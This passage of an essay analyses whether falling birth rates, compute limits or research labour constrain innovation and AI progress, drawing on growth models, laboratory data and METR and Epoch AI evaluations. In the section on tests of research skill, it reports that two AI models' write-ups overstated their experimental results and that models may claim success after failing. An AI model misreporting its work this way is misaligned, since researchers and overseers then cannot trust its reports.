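Hanson concludes that the world has roughly 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation left. This is close to what Jones's model implies, but the agreement is not independent confirmation. Expressed in years of progress at today's rate, the ceiling in Jones's model is

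ln(1 + βg/η) ÷ (βg).

Hanson's formula is the same, with the growth rate of the economy in place of βg. The economy grows by 2.9 percent a year and βg is 3 percent in the main example, so both versions give 43 years for a population that halves every 60 years.

The first 30 years are the more doubtful part of the total. Hanson says that his assumption of an abrupt switch from growth to decline overstates innovation, because a real economy would slow down beforehand. In Jones's model with β = 3, if the number of researchers stayed at today's level for 30 years and then halved every 60 years, the total would be 50 years' worth of progress instead of 73. A rising share of people in research would raise the total.

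In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy. Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, but a richer world has better tools for finding new ones, and growth has been roughly steady because these two effects cancel out. If the economy falls to half its peak, he says, it will produce at most half as many innovations a year. A reader objected that this describes a slowdown, while Hanson had written that innovation "grinds to a halt". Both descriptions fit, because a rate of innovation that halves every 60 years never reaches zero, but all future innovation would add up to about 87 years' worth at the starting rate.

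Another reader thought that Hanson had the causes backwards, since innovation made large populations possible. The reader also thought that better institutions could produce more innovation from a much smaller population. The first point is historically true but doesn't help much here, because births are now falling in the countries with the most technology. The second is a real gap in Hanson's argument. He anticipates this objection by saying that companies and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a 23-fold increase in research effort.

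His deadline also depends on the premise that total output will fall along with the population. If world output stopped growing but did not shrink, his formula would set no limit on innovation. A century at constant output would add 47 years' worth, and innovation would continue after that.

Around 2023, Hanson expected that reaching human-level AI by this deadline would be "quite a challenge", which already looks too pessimistic. Even by his own numbers, the deadline is near the end of the century, and nearly everyone who will do research before 2050 has already been born. Forecasters looking at the 2030s or 2040s can therefore ignore birth rates almost entirely and concentrate on how many people go into research and how far AI can replace them.

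### Seventy years of falling birth rates

Annual births worldwide fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, so the past offers some evidence of how fewer births affect growth. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compare 107 countries and, within the United States, 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most residents both live and work. They ask whether places with fewer births in 1950 grew more slowly after the children born that year reached working age.

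The comparison uses birth rates because workforce size is misleading. Prosperous places attract migrants and keep people alive longer, so growth can cause a larger population as well as result from one. Growth after 1970 can't have caused the births of 1950, though something else could have influenced both. The comparison also adjusts for each country's income in 1970 and its numbers of younger and older workers.

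Across countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26 percent higher output per working-age adult by 2020. In the United States, a similar difference in 1940 was associated with about 16 percent higher wages by 2020. The gap across countries appears only once the smaller generations reach working age, as one would expect if birth rates affected output.

The cross-country result is less secure than it appears. When Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, urbanisation and continent together, the estimate falls from 26 percent to 4 percent, with a margin of error several times as large. The American estimate falls by about half but remains clearly above zero. Some of their checks are also less informative than they seem, because in both main tables several estimates meant to use different weights are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying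 error.

Total output did not change significantly, meaning that higher output per worker made up for fewer workers. But the range of error for the 50-year comparison is wide, from about 22 percent lower to 30 percent higher. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that having fewer workers should directly reduce output by almost 10 percent, which is well inside that range. The 25-year comparisons are more precise and show slightly higher total output where births were lower, so a large loss seems unlikely.

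Countries with lower birth rates exported more high-tech goods, and their total factor productivity rose by about 16 percent more over 30 years for each one fewer birth per 100 people. A larger share of their patents was in computing, automation and labour-intensive industries. The proposed explanation is that companies short of young workers develop and adopt machines to replace them. The result for computing patents is fairly clear across countries, but the one for automation patents is significant only for the first decade, and most results for patents within the United States are too imprecise to show much.

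These are shares of patents, so they show a change in what people invented but not whether people invented more in total, which is what Jones's model is about.

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older, and deaths in the Second World War can be used to roughly separate the two effects. Civilian deaths were spread across all ages, while military deaths were mostly of young men. Among 31 countries, each 1 percent of the population lost in military deaths was associated with about 10 percent higher income per person in 1985. Each 1 percent lost in civilian deaths was associated with about 4 percent lower income, although that estimate could be due to chance. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that a scarcity of young workers encourages labour-saving technology. The civilian result is weak evidence for Jones's view that a smaller population is bad for progress.

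### Shared ideas and a worldwide decline

Countries share ideas, which limits what comparing them can show. Suppose that two countries both use technology from the whole world, which raises their output per worker by 2 percent a year. One has few young workers because its birth rate is low, so it adopts robots faster and grows by an extra half a percentage point. Then the number of researchers falls everywhere, and world technology adds only 1 percent a year. The first country now grows by 1.5 percent instead of 2.5, and the second by 1 percent instead of 2. The gap is still half a percentage point, so someone who studied only this gap would conclude, both before and after the slowdown, that low birth rates are good for growth.

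Acemoglu and colleagues remove growth common to all countries from their comparison, as such studies have to. They still conclude that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive long-run growth. That conclusion is too strong for models in which ideas spread between countries. Jones says explicitly that any country's living standards depend on the population of all the countries that create ideas. South Korea can have very few births and still use drugs, chips and software invented elsewhere. American commuting zones, which provide the most robust estimates, share ideas even more completely than countries do.

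The study is stronger evidence against Hanson's version of the argument, which depends on total output falling with the population. It suggests that automation can make up for a moderate shortage of workers, at least when the machines already exist or someone else can invent them. It is uncertain whether this holds for a large shortage. China's working-age population may fall from 1 billion at its peak to about 300 million by 2100, according to MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary from the research centre behind the study. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their data include no changes this fast.

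A worldwide shortage of young workers could also encourage invention more than a local one. A company that designs a robot for elderly care in Japan has one ageing country to sell to now and may have fifty in 2060, which would justify a larger research budget. The incentive to invent would grow while the number of potential inventors shrank. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger by comparing countries, because both apply to the whole world at once.

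Places that exchanged no ideas with their neighbours would make a better test, but they are rare and mostly prehistoric. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its technology over thousands of years. On nearby Flinders Island, an even smaller population died out. Kremer thought this kind of loss mattered little for the world as a whole, which has far more people and has writing.

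## Measurements of what limits AI research

A shortage of researchers matters less if AI can do their work, and AI already does more of that work in AI research than in other fields. But testing an idea usually requires training a model, which takes chips. Extra researchers, whether human or AI, will therefore add little at a laboratory that already has more good ideas than it can test. AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal without new hardware if a laboratory has chips to spare and too few good ideas.

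### Estimates from what laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from the choices of four laboratories. They treat research effort as a CES function of the two inputs. A laboratory that minimises its costs shifts towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, which gives

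ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

The slope σ is the elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, DeepSeek and Anthropic from 2014 to 2024. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two look like strong substitutes. They then tried a frontier version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the same research compute allows fewer experiments as those models grow. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is theoretically impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs needed in fixed proportions.

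A simple example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher rises 400-fold and the largest training run becomes 1,000 times bigger. Laboratories responded to a tenfold change in the price of raw compute by using 400 times as much per researcher, so the elasticity is log 400 ÷ log 10 = 2.6. But a full-size experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number of such experiments per researcher has fallen by a factor of only 2.5, so the elasticity for experiments is log 2.5 ÷ log 100 = 0.2.

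Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If methods that help small models reliably help large ones too, researchers can do most of their testing on small models, and raw compute is the relevant input. If many methods show their value only at full size, the frontier version is more accurate.

These data can't settle that, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every laboratory in every year, and they acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate contains no information about experiments, because with a fixed ratio, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The estimated elasticity reflects only how staff numbers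 moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute.

Compute per employee rose enormously because investors paid for bigger models, but the baseline regression treats all of that growth as a response to cheaper compute. The headcounts also include sales and office staff.

The assumed ratio of one to three may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one. A constant error would not change either elasticity, but there is little reason to think the ratio stayed constant for ten years.

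Whitfill and Wu say that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but this overstates how well the baseline version held up. With data from 2020 onwards, its elasticity falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different calculation of compute prices, it falls to 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements. How far the elasticity is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1. With equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited labour could raise research output about 300-fold at an elasticity of 0.89, but by only 19 percent at 0.2.

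Cunningham and colleagues call the existing estimates inconclusive and suggest better ways to measure the elasticity. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute, or save money by using AI agents as the extra labour. Cheapest of all would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The size of the change matters a lot, as the CES formula with equal weights shows:

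| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 2 times the labour | Research output with 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Doubling the labour would reveal a severe compute bottleneck, but managers could not reliably tell a 41 percent gain from a 47 percent one. A tenfold increase would make the cases much easier to tell apart, and AI agents make it affordable. Laboratories would also need to repeat the test with models of different sizes, because the two versions differ on whether a useful experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow.

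Company disclosures may supply some of the missing data without an experiment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. Several years of such figures would replace the one-third assumption, at least for Anthropic.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

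Another approach is to assume that compute limits research and work out what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Progress here is measured by an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. They found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

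Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule: the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. They start with two assumptions. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. As in Jones's model of technology, improvements become harder to find as A rises, but here they come from experiments, which take compute E:

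growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β.

For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. That gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

Now suppose that training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, and that one percent more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ percent. Then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

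These growth rates are logarithmic, so quadrupling every year is twice as fast as doubling every year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the historical trend. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

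The rule requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from past trends, since compute and the horizon have both grown steadily, which implies a constant ratio between their growth rates. They also checked it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each family. However, they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, so part of this evidence is indirect. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

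For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's spending projection, which stays close to the old growth rate until about 2028 and then slows. On this path, models reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they have to succeed 80 percent of the time, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. This delay is longer because models meet the harder standard later, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. Allowing for the flattening at the top lengthens the delays further, with the delay for a one-week horizon rising from two years to seven.

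Leaving researchers out of the equation for A is the most questionable step, because it assumes from the start that compute is the binding constraint. Whitfill and colleagues say that this excludes an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. In an appendix, they add human staff, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between people and compute. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small only because OpenAI's staff grows by a modest 60 percent a year, and AI agents could increase research labour much faster.

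### The acceleration of 2026

A year later, METR's figures no longer fit the old trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from about an hour in March 2025, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

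This contradicts the premise that the horizon grows at a constant rate, and probably the proportional rule too. Compute and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate until 2025, so the rule would require compute to grow roughly tenfold a year as well. The world's supply of AI computing power grows much more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's latest estimate and 3.3-fold by an earlier one that Cunningham and colleagues cite. One laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while, but it is unlikely to grow that much faster.

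AI agents may have supplied the extra progress by adding to research labour. In a rough check using the appendix formula, the horizon doubles every 8.6 months if compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold. If agents make total research labour grow tenfold a year, the doubling time falls to 5.6 months, and halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by only 28 percent. Research labour would have to grow about 170-fold a year to bring the doubling time down to 3.6 months. OpenAI's use of AI for its own coding did grow at that sort of pace. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for this had risen 100-fold in six months. But that share must have started very small, so total research labour grew far less.

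Reinforcement learning is another likely cause. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, of models' capability scores with their pretraining loss, which is their loss before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores only 137. Laboratories had used so little compute for reinforcement learning that they could multiply the amount cheaply. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training compute, increasing it further will cost as much as any other increase in compute.

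Progress in pretraining has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The loss alone doesn't show how much of this came from better algorithms, more compute or more suitable data. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so the figure may not apply to other text. Epoch AI found that the measured acceleration in capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

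Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated their compute. These models each took less than a quarter of the operations used to train Grok 3 in early 2025. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, so 10^26 to 10^27 operations is still plausible for the biggest runs of the year.

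Kaplan's statement casts doubt on the premise that training and experimental compute grow together. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, larger training runs account for about half of the growth in effective compute and better algorithms for the other half. Algorithms evidently contributed more than half at Anthropic in 2026.

A small final training run doesn't refute the premise that experiments limit algorithmic progress, because its size doesn't show how much compute went into the experiments that made it possible. Experiments seem to take most of the total. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, a shortage of chips would slow progress by reducing the number of experiments, even if no final run ever needed more than 10^26 operations.

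The disclosure also weakens one argument for a compute bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms help large models more than small ones. Algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier's scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, which they write as

capability = min(A, T) × T,

better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds the training compute T. Had laboratories already reached that point, they could hardly have advanced the frontier with runs smaller than those of early 2025. The limit may still exist at a higher level of A.

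The 2026 evidence can't answer Whitfill and colleagues' main question, because OpenAI's projected slowdown hasn't begun, but it makes their dates look obsolete. At the new pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027, before the slowdown could delay it. If horizons at 80 percent reliability are a fifth as long, they would reach a month in the spring of 2028, near the projected start of the slowdown. These dates extrapolate from a single trend, so they could be wrong. A slowdown would still delay any milestone that models hadn't reached when it began.

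### Research inside the laboratories

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research. METR saw internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck to further acceleration.

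Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion about bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that labour has already made progress about twice as fast without a matching acceleration in compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a limit later, a claim he had always found more convincing.

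In the CES formula with equal weights on compute and labour, extra labour can double research output only if the elasticity is above 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.2, it can do so only if compute has less than a sixteenth of the weight. Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate of about zero is therefore hard to reconcile with a twofold gain from labour. But the gain may be smaller. At the bottom of METR's range, with AI responsible for a little over half of the acceleration, labour would have sped up progress by 15 to 20 percent, which an elasticity of 0.2 allows. Davidson also thinks some of the acceleration occurred because progress was easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning.

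OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for individual tasks. When researchers gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The rate for all research tasks is probably lower than 46 percent, because researchers have little reason to hand over work they expect an agent to fail at.

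The differences between these rates matter more than their average. Suppose a researcher spends half the week monitoring runs and half writing serving code, and every success by an agent saves all the time the task would have taken. At OpenAI's rates, the researcher's work would take 48 percent as long as before, so output per researcher would roughly double. Perfect monitoring by agents would raise output only to 2.7 times its original level, while doubling their success rate on serving code to 50 percent would raise it to 2.8 times. The tasks that agents do badly limit the gain, and researchers spend most of their remaining time on them.

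OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, which is comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary, though the company's own costs are presumably lower. This spending suggests that skilled work is scarce enough to be worth buying in large amounts. Using agents also blurs the distinction between labour and compute, because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a laboratory replaced its staff with agents, compute would be its only scarce resource, and it would have to divide that compute between agents and experiments.

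### Tests of research skill

To relieve a compute bottleneck, AI has to get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), named after "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

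At that ratio, a laboratory could learn as much with 43 percent of the compute. An elasticity near zero would rule out this substitution of better judgement for chips. The ratio also suggests that choosing experiments no longer limits AI on problems of this kind, which leaves compute and the remaining engineering work. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the recruited experts may know less about such problems than researchers at the leading laboratories. The trend must also slow eventually, because some questions require a minimum number of experiments.

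Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Two models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

The models seem to have lacked a good idea, which would make skilled judgement the limiting step. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from that exposure and how much from greater ability. Compute may also have been a limit, since the budget of a few thousand dollars is about what OpenAI's median researcher spends on AI in a day or two. Running the same models with ten or a hundred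 times the budget would show whether more compute helps.

METR's latest tests included tasks without an automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

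These results conflict with *TasteVal* less than they seem to. Opus 5.5 is newer than Claude Fable 5, which may account for part of the difference. The tasks also require different kinds of judgement. In *TasteVal*, the model was given a question and had to find an efficient way to answer it. A researcher who designs an evaluation or a new training method also has to decide what is worth trying, often without quick feedback. AI may therefore reduce the compute needed to answer each question, while people still limit which questions a laboratory asks.

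The overstated write-ups suggest that researchers also need time to check models' work, since a model may report success when it has failed. If an agent produces ten results a day and a researcher needs two hours to verify each one, each day's results take 20 hours to check. Running more agents would only add to the backlog.

### Interviews with researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits, startups and large technology companies. Possible constraints on progress toward autonomous AI research came up in 16 of the interviews.

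| What the researchers described | Interviews (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Compute as a limiting factor | 11 |
| Data as a limiting factor | 5 |
| A distinction between having ideas and carrying them out | 15 |

Compute was the most frequently named input. Some people regarded it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, and others as a physical limit on explosive growth. One researcher thought the quality of data determined how far AI could improve itself. Another called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers.

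Many of the 15 who separated ideas from execution expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was specifically validation, since a model can easily generate many ideas but has trouble telling good ones from bad. Epoch AI's test a year later fits that description fairly well.

Interviews like these are good for identifying possible constraints and learning how they work in practice. They are much worse at ranking constraints, because 11 mentions of compute and 5 of data don't mean that slightly relaxing the compute constraint would help twice as much. A researcher who waits every week for chips knows that more chips would help, but may never notice what the laboratory loses by having too few good colleagues. Field and colleagues asked where the constraints lay, which is a less precise question than how much progress would follow from doubling one input.

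Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only one in seven took part. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts and recommendations. Field developed the categories for the answers without a second person to check them. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The companies' researchers see unpublished results, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

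The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration of 2026. Participants talked about models that could handle software tasks of one or two hours, and several named a 40-hour horizon as a milestone. Public models have since come more than halfway to that milestone, so a researcher who named human time as the main constraint in 2025 might well give a different answer now.

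## Economic models that follow several constraints at once

AI could speed up the supply of ideas, but the rest of the economy would still need people, energy and equipment to use them. Economists study this with models in which several inputs grow together. A modeller specifies how the inputs combine, how each one grows and how people divide their money among them, and a computer then calculates the results year by year. The calculation determines which constraint is binding, so the modeller doesn't have to choose it.

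Unlike the data-centre example, these models can let people respond when an input becomes scarce, by spending more to expand its supply or by finding ways to need less of it. The results therefore depend on how much substitution and delay the modeller allows.

### Weak links and slow automation

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a long list of necessary tasks and set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so firms gradually automate more tasks.

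Automating a task brings no gain at first. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs on that day stay the same. The gain comes afterwards. If machines improve by 4 percent a year and people by 0.5 percent, then after twenty years the machine is 2.2 times as productive as it was, while a worker would have been only 1.1 times as productive. This gives

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people,

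where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else unrelated to machines. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures in percent a year are roughly

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6.

Nearly all productivity growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people. A near-zero baseline rate of improvement for people is plausible because the productivity data already exclude gains from longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti note that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

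They also calculate what would have happened if firms had automated nothing new after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the improvements would have applied to a shrinking part of total costs.

These results depend on knowing how many tasks firms have automated, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them was automated in each decade. For private business, it estimated a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could explain almost all growth. The estimates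 have also changed between versions. Balsinde (2026), in the seminar summary *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that the estimated lead was 5 percent a year in February 2026.

### Unlimited software

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that Americans would be just 2 percent richer. The calculation uses the same ceiling as the CES examples, with the tasks' share of GDP, s, as their weight:

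new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work, half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The 2 percent figure assumes an elasticity of 0.5. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use elsewhere, the gain is less than 1 percent. The conclusion for software holds across the whole range of elasticities, but the gain from cognitive work depends heavily on the elasticity. An essay by Jones, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), also gives a gain of 19 percent for cognitive work, but counts cognitive work as half of all inputs. With that share, a 19 percent gain matches an elasticity of 0.2, the value in a later version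 of the paper.

The table leaves the output of every other task unchanged, which makes the gains from automating cognitive work look too small. If AI did all of it, the people who used to do it could move to other tasks. If the inputs this frees, a third of the economy's total, were as productive in the remaining tasks as the inputs already there, output of those tasks would rise by half, and GDP would rise by almost 80 percent instead of 19. The actual gain is probably in between, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

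The calculation also leaves out new uses. Free software might let firms automate tasks that people do now, and these tasks are not part of the 2 percent.

The history of computers offers some support for a low elasticity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share of income should have risen as they became cheaper. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that the elasticity is below 1.

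Cheaper computing lowers that share when the elasticity is below 1, but using computers for more tasks raises it. The rise in the 1990s probably reflects new uses such as the web. Heavy spending on AI data centres could raise the share again without any change in the elasticity, so a future rise would not prove the model wrong.

### Simulated growth paths

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let the economy spend part of its output on research. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines make it worthwhile to automate more tasks, including research tasks. The resulting rise in output pays for more research.

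The model's growth forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 percentage points a year, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 percentage points, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 show almost the same results for the slower rate, but for the faster rate they show growth reaching 13 percent in 2040.

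An approximate formula shows what separates the two. Let

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ growth of total output.

If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes, and if it is below 1, growth settles at a finite rate. The historical figures (the slow case) give a Φ of (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1, and the computer industry's give about 2. In the slow case, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase Φ to 1.3, so growth would eventually explode, though that could still take a very long time.

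A more exact calculation puts Φ at 0.95 in the slow case. Growth then settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05 = 19% a year,

although the economy takes far longer than a century to get close to that. A Φ of 0.90 would give only 9 percent. The formula also assumes that the population grows by 1 percent a year forever. With a constant population, long-run growth in the slow case would be zero, which agrees with Jones's earlier work on population decline.

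The long run also depends on whether people will always have to do some tasks. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti chose that rate by introspection. In the slow simulation, the path with permanent human tasks and the path with full automation look the same for about 75 years, so decades of growth data could not show which path the economy is on.

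### The case for faster automation

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of this framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people around 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because learning now carries over from one task to another. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost none of this change.

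The evidence for such a fast timetable is weaker for physical work than for software. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and extends the pattern to robots. A programming agent can practise thousands of times an hour on a computer, but a robot has to handle real wiring, and someone has to manufacture it. Bayesian Investor concedes that weak links will remain after 2030, but expects them to be inputs such as energy rather than human labour. The elasticity would then still determine how tightly energy limits everything else.

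*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) suggests several changes to Jones and Tonetti's model, including letting researchers direct their efforts at bottlenecks. In the simulations, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors work hardest where a solution would pay most, as they did when weavers ran short of yarn. This change would speed up growth in the model, but by less than it might seem, because the historical automation rate already reflects inventors' focus on bottlenecks.

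Another suggestion is to let people and machines do a task together. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a computer never makes a person better at one. If AI helps an electrician find a fault in half the time, output rises on a task that nobody has automated. People could then improve at their tasks by well over 0.5 percent a year, and the permanent weak links would hold growth back less.

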